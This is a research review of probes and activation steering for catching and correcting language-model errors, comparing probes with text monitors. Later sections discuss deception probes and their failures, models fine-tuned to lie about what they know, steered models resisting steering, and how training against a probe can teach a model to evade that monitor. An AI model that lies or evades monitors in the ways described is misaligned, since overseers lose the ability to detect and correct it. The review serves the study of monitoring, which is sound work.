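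The absence of corrections is also surprising, because random disturbances usually flip a few wrong answers to right ones by luck, as Basu and colleagues' random vector did for 7 of 79 missed hazards. Roy and colleagues do not report how many answers changed at all, so their steering may have had little effect on the text. Their probes were also weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studied models giving in to users, found a similar pattern. Removing directions with scores of 0.632 and 0.710 from the activations changed nothing, but removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the behaviour by 4.8 percentage points.

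One way to deal with missing facts is to test only questions the model can sometimes answer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, gave three models 4,000 factual questions and collected one standard answer and five random samples for each. In 71, 33 and 35 cases respectively, the standard answer was wrong but at least one sample was right. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these errors, while a random vector corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. However, the steering vector pushed the models towards saying "I don't know", so the result is weak evidence about vectors designed to produce correct answers.

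### Probes compared with the model's own confidence

Roy and colleagues also checked whether they needed a probe to find the errors. They used a simple measure of confidence, the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer.

| Model | Parameters | Correct answers | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
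| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 billion | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better than the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The gap for Pythia-6.9B is 0.157 in the paper's abstract but 0.101 in its table, and the gap for Qwen is 0.087 in the introduction but 0.081 in the table. The figures above follow the table, where the gaps match the AUROCs beside them.

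Later work on computer code had similar results. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, cite both Basu and Roy and ask the same question about diffusion models, which write a program by filling in masked text over several passes. In one such model, the probe's AUROC for telling working programs from failing ones was 0.842, against 0.838 for a confidence measure. In a conventional code model, the probe scored 0.677 and confidence 0.703. Steering the diffusion model towards working programs lowered its success rate from 43% to 39%. In a follow-up with 30 tasks, the unsteered model solved 15 and the steered one 14. The samples were small (the first confidence comparison used only 19 problems), but nothing in them suggests the triage result was specific to medicine.

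A probe that does no better than confidence could still be useful if it found different errors. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested this by adding activations to a detector that already used everything else available, including the prompt, the answer's text, its token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Activations raised the detector's AUROC by about 0.004 when models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The first task left little room for improvement, because the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for one model. These results suggest that a probe adds only a little information to the other signals.

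Roy and colleagues see timing as the probe's main advantage, because a probe can flag a question before the model starts to answer, while confidence is available only once the answer has started. An early flag could help a clinic stop a dangerous reply before any of it reaches the patient, although a clinic that can hold back a finished draft doesn't need one. The early signal was also weak, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.66 in the four models above one billion parameters.

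Before the answer begins, the activations can reflect only the prompt, so the probe may just be recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in a model's reasoning, activations added little across different questions once the baseline included question difficulty, though they still helped to tell right from wrong answers to the same question. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, found the early signal more informative. On medical exam questions, their probe reached an AUROC of 0.63 before the answer began, compared with 0.53 for a classifier that read the question's text. The same model's activations at the end of the answer gave 0.83, so waiting for the draft made the flag far more reliable.

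### Exam questions that the model usually gets right

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, mostly avoided the problem of missing facts. Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 10,178 medical exam questions ten times. Liu selected the questions that the model got right at least six times, and labelled a wrong answer to one of these "overthinking" if it followed long reasoning. Such answers made up 31% of all wrong answers. The model could evidently answer these questions correctly, so it had knowledge that steering might recover.

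The probe for overthinking was much weaker than the triage probe. It distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, while always guessing "other" would have given 66.7%. It detected only about a third of the overthinking cases.

Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model on 1,273 new questions. They included vectors based on differences between averages, vectors taken from the probe's weights, steering at several layers at once, vectors from the end of the prompt and combinations of up to five directions. The best configuration raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to +4.4. The worst lowered it by 12.1 points. Several configurations clearly reduced accuracy, although Liu's abstract describes all 29 effects as approximately zero. Each test had only about a 20% chance of detecting a gain of 2.5 points, so one of the methods could still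 have a small benefit. Nine further configurations on Qwen 2.5 7B changed accuracy by less than one point.

The steering did affect the answers. One typical configuration corrected 32% of the wrong answers and made 17% of the right ones wrong. Because the model was right about twice as often as it was wrong, this came to roughly 142 corrections and 144 new errors. Liu also confirmed that the same code could make the model refuse more requests, which the other two studies did not check.

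Steering only when the probe predicts an error might avoid the damage, but it did not reliably change accuracy when Liu tried it on 300 questions, checking the probe at every token. The changes across four versions ranged from −3.0 to +2.7 points. The simplest version, which steered whenever the probe's estimated chance of a correct answer was below one half, steered at more than 93% of tokens. A small trained network that adjusted the steering to each activation did better. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct answers wrong, for a gain of 2.8 points.

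Asking the model repeatedly worked better than any of these corrections. Liu had the model answer each test question ten times and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy by 7.4 points to 72.7%. Overthinking errors are wrong answers to questions the model usually gets right, so voting fixes all of them by definition, but the definition did not guarantee the gain over the whole test set. Voting takes ten times as much computation as answering once. At least one of the ten answers was right for 94.2% of the questions, so voting sometimes rejected a correct answer.

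The probe could also repair errors when it was used to choose between finished answers. Selecting the answer with the highest probe score out of ten gave 70.7% accuracy, two points below voting. With three answers, the probe reached 70.6% and voting 69.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. In Liu's experiments, the internal signal therefore helped with repair when the model had already written a correct answer for the probe to select, even though steering failed.

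### Withholding answers and passing them on

Liu used a correctness probe to decide which answers to withhold. The probe's AUROC was 0.610 on the test questions, down from 0.716 on held-out answers from the training questions. The best of five simple uncertainty measures, computed from the token probabilities or the size of the activations, reached 0.569. Asking the model to state its confidence gave 0.635, but the changed prompt also lowered the model's accuracy by 5.7 points.

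With an AUROC of 0.610, the score flags many correct answers along with the wrong ones. When the system answered only the 60% of questions with the highest scores, accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. It withheld about 509 answers, of which about 211 were wrong and 298 were right, so a clinician reviewing them would find almost six in ten correct. Withholding these answers removed half of the model's wrong answers, while withholding 509 at random would have removed 40%.

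Sadeghi and Becker's "I don't know" vector is another way to withhold answers. It made the three models abstain on an additional 44%, 30% and 18% of the errors on which their sampled answers varied. For errors that a model repeated in at least four of five samples, the increases were only 5, 4 and 2 percentage points. The models also lost 7%, 3% and 1% of their correct answers. Applying the vector only when a probe flagged the question reduced this loss in two of the models, but triggering it with a simple uncertainty measure worked about as well overall. Neither trigger solves the problem of confident errors, which readers are probably least likely to question.

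Alkiek and colleagues come closest to a direct test of flagging. Their system, HARISSA, is meant for organisations that run a small model on their own computers, for instance because they can't send patient records to an outside company. It applies a probe at the end of each answer. If the probe predicts that a quick answer is wrong, the model tries again with step-by-step reasoning. If the probe also predicts that the final answer is wrong, the system withholds it and refers the question to a person.

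The first use worked well. On medical exam questions, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 78.8% correctly without extended reasoning and 86.2% when it reasoned about every question. When the probe's output determined which questions got extended reasoning, the model reasoned about only 29% of them and answered 85.7% of all questions correctly. The average time per question was 33 seconds instead of 81. The probe's flags led to second attempts that corrected errors, without anyone altering the model's activations while it was answering.

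In the second use, the system referred 8.7% of the questions to a person, which avoided 32% of its wrong answers. Referring the same number at random would have avoided about 9%. Alkiek and colleagues also compared the probe with three confidence signals. When each method referred 10% of questions, the probe left the fewest wrong answers in five of six comparisons. On a set of general reasoning problems, for example, 4.9% of all questions still received a wrong answer with the probe, compared with 7.6% with the best alternative they describe.

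This result is more favorable to probes than Roy's or Liu's, perhaps partly because Alkiek and colleagues trained the model itself to make correctness easier to read from its activations. That training raised the probe's AUROC on the medical questions from about 0.71 to 0.83. An operator who can only attach a probe to a finished model should expect weaker results.

However, no person reviewed the referred questions in the experiment, and the calculation treats each referral as an error avoided, at a fixed cost. The published percentages imply that about 53% of the referred medical answers were wrong and 47% were right. If a reviewer answered 80% of those questions correctly, the overall reduction in errors would be about 20% instead of 32%. A reviewer who answered fewer than 47% correctly would leave the system with more errors than if it had referred no questions.

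## Why correction often fails and where changing internal states has worked

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why steering did little to reduce errors that probes could detect: the signal may accompany the error without causing it, later layers may cancel the change, or the change may disrupt computation the model needs. Other attempts to change a model's internal states have worked well, mostly on different kinds of problems.

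### Signals that do not cause the error

A probe learns whatever features best predict its labels, whether or not those features help cause the error. Suppose one number in the activations is on average 1 unit higher for hazardous messages than for harmless ones, but also rises when a patient writes emotionally. A second number also rises with emotional writing, but has the same average for both kinds of message. If both numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and their correlation within each group is 0.8, the first number alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number removes much of the variation due to emotion and raises the AUROC to 0.88. The best probe therefore has weights of 1 and −0.8. Using those weights as a steering vector would lower the second number by 0.8 units for every unit added to the first, even though the second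 number's average doesn't differ between hazardous and harmless messages. Steering with the difference of averages, (1, 0), would change only the first number.

Sadeghi and Becker measured this effect in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions ranging from the best probe to the difference of averages, and set the strength of each so that all disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. The best probes for truthfulness had AUROCs of at least 0.96, but as steering vectors they shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of averages did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of averages.

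This explains why a probe's weights can make a poor steering vector, but it can't explain most of the failures in medicine and trivia, where researchers mainly used differences of averages. These differences can also pick up something incidental, such as the writing style of one group of messages.

A more direct test of cause is to erase the direction. If d is the direction, scaled to length 1, the software computes

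h ← h − (h·d)d,

which removes the part of each activation that lies along d. If the direction only accompanies errors, erasing it should make little difference. When Liu erased the overthinking direction at one layer, the model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 3.6 points: 131 wrong answers became right and 177 right answers became wrong. On a subset of 300 questions, the loss was 3.9 points, while erasing ten random directions changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average and never cost more than 2 points. So the model does seem to use something along this direction. The evidence is modest, since a variant that adjusted for the spread within each group cost only 2.1 points, which could be chance. Liu's abstract also gives the method the name of a more elaborate technique, LEACE, which Liu did not run in full.

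Timing may also be part of the problem. A probe for overthinking had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 54.4% just before the model began its answer and 62.3% by the end, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the signal therefore appears while the model is writing, and a vector computed from finished answers may reflect the result of bad reasoning rather than its cause. But vectors taken from the end of the prompt didn't help either, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

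### Changes that later layers cancel

Each layer adds to the running sum, so a later layer can offset the steering. Basu and colleagues suspected this had happened when their autoencoder method changed no answers.

Models can sometimes recover from steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used autoencoder features to steer models away from their assigned task. About 3.8% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering was still on. Smaller models did this less often. Switching off 26 features associated with recovery reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. The model can't tell harmful steering from helpful steering, so it could also resist steering meant to correct it.

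But this kind of recovery is rare, and it is visible in the text. It doesn't show that later layers cancelled the change in the triage experiment. To test that, researchers would have to measure how much of the added vector remains in the activations several layers later. Cancellation also explains Liu's results poorly, because steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in reruns of three conditions.

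### Directions shared with useful computation

Liu's preferred explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with computation the model needs for answering the question. To measure the overlap, Liu sorted wrong answers into overthinking, factual errors and faulty logic. For each type, Liu took the average activation for correct answers minus the average for that type, and scaled the result to length 1. The mean of these vectors gives a shared direction, which roughly separates correct answers from wrong ones of any type. The specificity ratio of a vector v is the share of its squared length that remains after removing the part along the shared direction:

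specificity = |v − part of v along the shared direction|² / |v|².

For overthinking, the ratio was 0.12, so 88% of the vector's squared length lay along the shared direction. Steering against overthinking is therefore much the same as steering towards correct answers in general. Steering along the shared direction gave the worst result in Liu's study. In the reruns, the steered model also favoured one answer letter, choosing it for 33% to 52% of questions.

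This is equally consistent with steering disturbing useful computation and with the direction being a necessary part of correct reasoning, as Liu acknowledges. The erasure test can't distinguish between the two.

For comparison, Liu computed a refusal direction from 20 harmless and 20 harmful prompts. Its specificity ratio was 0.999, and steering along it worked modestly, raising refusals on 50 borderline prompts from 4 to 9 at the best setting. Liu suggests that the ratio could help predict which behaviours steering can change.

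The suggestion rests on two data points, overthinking and refusal, and the comparison is uneven because only the overthinking vector helped define the shared direction. When Liu included refusal in the average, the ratio rose to 0.335 for overthinking and fell to 0.851 for refusal. A high ratio also isn't enough to make a direction useful. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would score about 0.9998 on average, yet random vectors rarely steer a model usefully. A low ratio may still be a warning sign, but someone would have to test it on many more behaviours.

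A simpler obstacle is that wrong answers differ from one another, so one fixed vector can't suit them all. When Liu shifted the activations for overthinking by the difference between their average and the average for correct answers, only 58% of them moved closer to the correct group. This variation may be why the small trained network, which adjusted its shift to each activation, did somewhat better than any fixed vector.

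### Behaviours that steering can change

Steering has worked better when the same kind of shift is right for many different questions. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) was an early success on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to tempt models into repeating common misconceptions. Each layer's attention step consists of several parallel units called heads. The researchers trained a probe on every head in LLaMA 7B, chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted those heads' outputs towards the average for true answers at each new token. Their main score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment".

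With directions found from 5% of the questions, the intervention raised the score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better, at 49.5%, and combining the two gave 51.4%. Gains were larger in two models fine-tuned from LLaMA on instructions or conversations. Alpaca's score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% and Vicuna's from 51.5% to 74.0%. However, the intervention also made Vicuna's answers vaguer, lowering their informativeness from about 93% to 84%. When Alpaca only had to rank a true answer above the false ones, its accuracy rose by just 4 points, to 31.9%.

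A model has probably read both a common myth and its correction, so a general push towards caution can bring out the right answer to many of these questions. It doesn't help with facts that the model lacks. Roy and colleagues corrected nothing on the TriviaQA dataset. Li, Patel and colleagues reported a small gain on it, but their model only had to choose between the right answer and a plausible false one.

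Later results on TruthfulQA are mixed. Liu steered the newer Llama 3.1 8B using a difference of averages and gained between 0.3 and 3.1 points on 417 questions, but none of the gains were distinguishable from chance. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a newer method beat prompting on TruthfulQA in all three models it covered, and on tests of personality and emotion.

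Style and topic are easier still to change, because changing them requires no knowledge of the right answer. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, trained a nonlinear predictor for each layer, found the direction its predictions were most sensitive to, and added that direction at every layer. As few as 64 labelled prompts were enough for a concept. They steered models towards other human languages, programming languages, Shakespearean English and chosen ratings in product reviews, and towards several concepts at once. They could also steer a model towards made-up answers, which is much easier than steering it towards facts it lacks.

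An operator who wants a different style can also ask for it in the prompt, and several benchmarks have compared prompting with steering. In *AxBench* (2025), which scores how well a model brings a given concept into its answers, prompting beat every method that changed activations, according to Liu's summary. The gap has narrowed since. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select autoencoder features and came close to the results of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) varied the strength of steering from token to token and compared well with prompting on AxBench, but prompting was still better at complex instructions. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering matched or beat prompting for the broadest descriptions of a behaviour but fell well behind as the descriptions became more specific.

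Asking the model to tell a patient what black stools may mean is a very specific request. If these results carry over to triage, a clinic that wants the model to try again should therefore probably add a written warning to the prompt before considering steering. But prompting is not a dependable fix for faulty reasoning. Liu tried ten prompt variants on the medical exam questions, and none reliably raised accuracy. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 63.0%. The overthinking errors were hard to fix in a single attempt by either method.

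### Intervening only when a probe calls for it

A push that corrects some answers will usually spoil others, so it makes sense to leave good answers alone. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, built a method called MERA around this idea. They trained a linear probe to predict the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability it gives to the correct label. The operator sets a target α. If the predicted error w·h is at or below α, nothing happens. Otherwise the software adds

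v = ((α − w·h) / |w|²) w,

which is the smallest change that brings the predicted error down to exactly α. With a target of 0.4, an activation with a predicted error of 0.7 gets a push six times as large as one with a predicted error of 0.45.

Lowering the predicted error doesn't necessarily lower the real one. Hedström and colleagues therefore tried ten targets on a separate set of labelled examples and steered only if accuracy rose by more than a safety margin. By their formula, with 500 examples and a 1% risk of being wrong, the margin is almost 9 percentage points. If no target passes, MERA doesn't steer on that task.

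Tests of MERA covered six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and read each model's answers in two ways. On three simple tasks (spam detection, sentiment and yes/no questions), MERA improved accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of task, model and reading, and at best removed 87% of the errors. On two sets of exam questions, it improved accuracy in 3 of 24 combinations. In nearly all the other cases, accuracy did not change. A small model may get a simple labelling task wrong because it favours one label, and steering it away from that label can fix the error. Calibration protected the models from harmful steering but did little to help correct errors on exam questions.

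Refusal is an even clearer case of a response that suits every flagged request. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, describe SafeSwitch, in which one probe estimates the chance that a request is harmful and another estimates the chance that the model will comply. The software multiplies the two after the model has written three tokens. If the product is above 0.5, it switches on a "refusal head", a set of trained weights that makes refusals more likely. The weights act on the model's final step, where it converts activations into words, so SafeSwitch doesn't steer in the strict sense. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

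| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless but suspicious-sounding requests answered | Answers preferred to a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 58.1% | 73.5% | 32.6% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 49.4% | 63.5% | 29.9% |
| Refusal head always on | 2.3% | 36.5% | 17.2% |
| Refusal head switched on by probes | 6.6% | 62.5% | 30.6% |

The probes kept most of the safety gain and avoided most of the damage. SafeSwitch refused about as many harmless requests as the safety instruction did, and stopped far more harmful ones. The share of harmless requests answered still fell by 11 percentage points, and by 20 or more in two of the other three models. The 6.6% figure is also optimistic, because Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on requests from the same benchmark. With a refusal head trained only on a different benchmark, the model answered 29.6% of the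 harmful requests.

A model can refuse without being able to produce the right answer, and whether it refuses is usually settled in the first few words. In the clinic, this design could stop the reply about heating pads. It would tell the patient to seek urgent care only if the developers had trained the refusal head to do so, and it would then work much like a fixed notice.

Selective intervention might look better simply because it intervenes less. To check this, Sadeghi and Becker weakened their constant "I don't know" steering until it lost as many correct answers as the probe-triggered version. The triggered version still turned more of the uncertain errors into abstentions, with increases of 29 percentage points versus 25 in Llama, 25 versus 12 in Qwen, and 17 versus 15 in Gemma. But a repair triggered by a probe misses any error that the probe misses.

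### Using a probe to train the model

Probes can also help change a model before anyone uses it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to deal with false claims in its own long answers. One pair of probes locates factual claims and flags those that are probably false. The model then decides, in a separate context, whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim. Another pair of probes scores the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards, making high-scoring responses more likely.

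The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Changes in the model's unaided answers accounted for only 10 of those 58 points, and resolving the flagged claims accounted for another 13. The remaining 35 came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Without these insertions, the trained system reduced false claims by 31%. The untrained model achieved a similar reduction when it had the probes' flags and inserted its own corrections, so more than half of the full gain was available without training the model.

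Missing knowledge limited this system as well. The probes caught 56% of the false claims. Of those, the model replaced 22% with a correct claim and properly retracted 36%, so only about one false claim in eight ended up corrected. In choosing among 256 attempts per claim, the scoring probes did nearly 15 points better than the model did when it rated the attempts in words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final answers, so any systematic mistakes it made could have inflated the results. Prasad and colleagues checked some of its judgements by hand.

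Training a model on a probe's scores makes the probe less independent as a monitor. Suppose the probe gives high scores to a certain kind of false claim. Training will make the model more likely to produce that kind of claim, and the same probe won't flag it. The probe then misses a larger share of the model's errors, so a low flag rate is weaker evidence that the answers are sound. Optimising a model against other kinds of monitor can also make them less reliable.

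As precautions, Prasad and colleagues ran the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original model during training and kept the probes that flag claims out of the reward. They concluded that learning the intended behaviour had been easier for the model than evading the probes, but warned that further training might change this. Both pairs of probes learned from Gemini's labels, so they may miss the same errors Gemini misses. A clinic that used probes to train its model would need to check the result with a monitor trained on labels from another source, such as its own physicians.

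## Benchmark tests of what probes add to monitors that read text

Operators can already flag dangerous messages with a text monitor, which classifies prompts and answers from their words alone. A probe is worth adding if it uses less compute or catches dangerous messages that the text monitor misses. Benchmarks show that probes use far less compute. The evidence that they catch additional dangerous messages is much weaker, partly because few researchers have compared a probe with a text classifier trained on the same examples.

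### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with monitors that read text on high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent situations and write messages about them in different tones, lengths and languages. Words such as "minor" or "trivial" gave away too many of the first examples, so the researchers used a word-counting classifier to find and remove those. They trained a probe on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B with the synthetic messages and tested it on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes, mental health posts and requests designed to provoke harmful answers. The probe's mean AUROC was above 0.91.

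Some of the text monitors were language models prompted to say whether a conversation was high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned the others on the synthetic messages used to train the probe. The probe did better than every 1-billion-parameter monitor and a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter one, but worse than a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor and prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters.

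If the operator is already running Llama 70B to answer the user, the probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. An 8-billion-parameter monitor needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. In a cascade, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor read only the 40% of conversations on which the probe was least certain, and the pair did as well as that monitor did when it read every conversation. Adding the probe to the best text monitor, the prompted Llama 70B, saved computation but did not raise its peak score.

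It is harder to tell whether the probe detected anything that a text monitor couldn't. GPT-4o labelled the test conversations by reading them, so the correct answer was always available from the text. The probe also read the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model, while the largest fine-tuned text monitor had 12 billion parameters, so the probe may have won because of the larger model. On one set of harmful requests, for example, it beat every text monitor except the prompted Llama 70B, the same model the probe read. Fine-tuning Llama 70B as a text classifier would have separated the effect of model size from the effect of reading activations.

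The test sets were also easier than real traffic. Half of the conversations were high-stakes, and McKenzie and colleagues had discarded those that GPT-4o rated ambiguous. In a small set of handwritten examples, the probe wrongly flagged one about someone who had collected a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". The probe sometimes gave lower scores to harmful requests that were hidden inside harmless ones or phrased as jokes.

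Training the probe on as few as 32 additional labelled conversations from its intended setting improved its results, and with more of them it outperformed the prompted Llama 70B. The researchers didn't give the text monitors the same extra training, so this is good evidence that such labels help the probe but weak evidence that probes use them better than text monitors would.

### Asking a question before probing

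*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tests "prompted probing." This method adds a question about the monitored property after the text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and trains a probe on the activations at the last token before the model answers. The question may lead the model to gather relevant information at that token. However, the model must process the text again, so the method loses much of the compute savings of an ordinary probe.

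The two OpenAI researchers also tested probes on sparse autoencoder features. Their autoencoder split GPT-4o's activations into about 500,000 features. They took each feature's highest value in the passage and trained the probe on the 1,000 features that differed most between the two groups of examples. This method needs no extra pass through the language model once the autoencoder is trained.

They compared these methods on harassment, violence, film reviews and wrong answers to factual questions. Prompted probes usually did best among the probes when there were few labels. With many labels, autoencoder probes generally caught up, and even ordinary probes could beat GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers. Autoencoder probes trained on English passages did relatively poorly on other languages, where prompted probes did better.

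All the probes did much better than GPT-4o's own verdict at spotting wrong factual answers. They may have detected knowledge that the model has but doesn't report, or they may have learned which kinds of question it gets wrong. The study kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times, so whether an answer was wrong depended entirely on the question. A text classifier trained on the same labels might have learned the same pattern, but the study didn't include one. Tillman and Mossing acknowledge this gap, and mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, roughly matched their best methods on harassment and violence.

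A second classifier that received both the probe's score and the model's verdict did no better than the stronger of the two alone. On these tasks, then, a well-trained probe could replace the model's verdict, but using both caught little that the better one missed.

### Deception probes and their false alarms

Probes might be more useful for detecting lies than harassment, because a lie can look exactly like an honest statement. To train a deception probe in 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues told a model to act as either an honest or a deceptive person and gave it the same factual statement to make under each instruction. The probe learned to distinguish the two instructions using the model's activations during the statement. The researchers excluded the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the finished statement was true. On more realistic tests, such as a model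 concealing insider trading, its AUROC was above 0.96.

In the best-known result, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying what appears to be a mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging the scores of its tokens, but the code set the threshold so that 1% of all tokens in the harmless replies exceeded it, which does not ensure a 1% false alarm rate for whole replies. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold using whole-reply scores, the share caught on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

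At these rates, 100,000 replies containing 100 deceptive ones would produce 73 correct flags and 999 false ones. This assumes the harmless replies resemble the ordinary ones used to set the threshold. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that earlier work found such probes often flagged fiction and role-play. That would raise the false alarm rate for any service whose users ask for stories.

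Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt the probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets, where its mean AUROC was only 0.689. On a dataset whose prompts pressured the model to misstate facts it knew, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance between probes, far more than the choice of layer or training facts. The best single probe raised the mean to 0.721. Choosing the best instruction for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but the researchers chose after seeing the results, and the best of about twenty attempts will look good partly by luck.

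Probes trained on examples from each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained enough information to separate the lies in almost every dataset. Natarajan and colleagues did not train a text classifier on the replies, so the words alone may have contained enough information too.

Most of these tests use prompts to instruct or pressure models to lie. Cooney and colleagues also fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One treated its user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers tested three detectors on these models and on models prompted to lie, including a "did you lie?" probe, which reads the activations at the token where the model answers that question. Another detector uses only the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions.

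| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-or-deceptive probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still scored a lie the model had been trained to tell above an honest reply three times in four, but at its threshold it was barely better than guessing. A new threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when the model was given a secret about the user's gender in a prompt instead of through training, so fine-tuning probably weakened the signal.

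GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the reply and the model's written reasoning, reached 0.82 on the trained lies and beat both probes. However, the choice of cases favored it. To be sure that a model held the hidden belief, Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which its written reasoning revealed that belief. This removed the cases in which a reader of the reasoning would be most likely to fail and a probe would be most valuable. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. Nobody knows yet whether the same is true of trained lies.

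### What the probes were reading

A high AUROC doesn't show which part of the input a probe depends on. The simplest way to find out is to remove part of the input and score the probe again. The audit *probing is not enough a validity audit for any probe* did this for a probe meant to detect whether a model was aware of being monitored. Deleting a single tag from the prompt lowered the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.50, while deleting a random stretch of text of the same length made little difference. The probe was detecting the tag, which a text search could have done.

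Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, applied the same idea to detectors that judge whether a case breaks a written rule. For example, if a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days and the company has kept it for 400, a detector should flag the case. It should not flag the same case under a rule that allows the company to keep the data for two years. They built a probe from the difference between average activations for compliant and violating cases, and tested it in 20 areas of regulation. They first removed a field that stated the outcome in words, such as the size of the fine. They then retrained the probe with parts of the remaining text missing, and did the same with a classifier that only counts words.

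| Text supplied | Probe AUROC | Word-count AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and case | 0.952 | 0.896 |
| Case without the rule | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| Rule without the case | 0.563 | 0.588 |

Deleting the rule, shuffling it or replacing it with a rule from another area did not hurt the probe's performance. The probe was responding to cases that sound like violations. A direction that the researchers had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones reached a mean AUROC of 0.914 on the same cases, so much of the probe's success may have come from detecting a negative tone. The probe clearly beat the best simple method in 11 of the 20 areas, one fewer than the minimum Sadhu and colleagues had set before the experiment.

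These results may only show that the dataset can be solved without reading the rule. To exclude this possibility, Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 sets of two rules and two cases, in which each case breaks one rule and complies with the other. For example, one rule might require companies to delete data within 90 days and the other to store it for at least 90 days, while one company keeps its data for 30 days and another for 400. Neither the rule nor the case alone determines the answer, and the word-count classifier scored exactly 0.500.

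Existing probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on these sets, and the best probe trained on them reached 0.670. A text monitor designed to read a supplied rule also scored low, at 0.535. In a separate test, it correctly identified which rule applied more than 90% of the time, but changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases when researchers replaced that rule with one that allowed the conduct. An 8-billion-parameter language model scored 0.507 when limited to a one-token answer and 0.849 when allowed to reason step by step, although researchers ran the step-by-step test on only 40 of the 200 sets.

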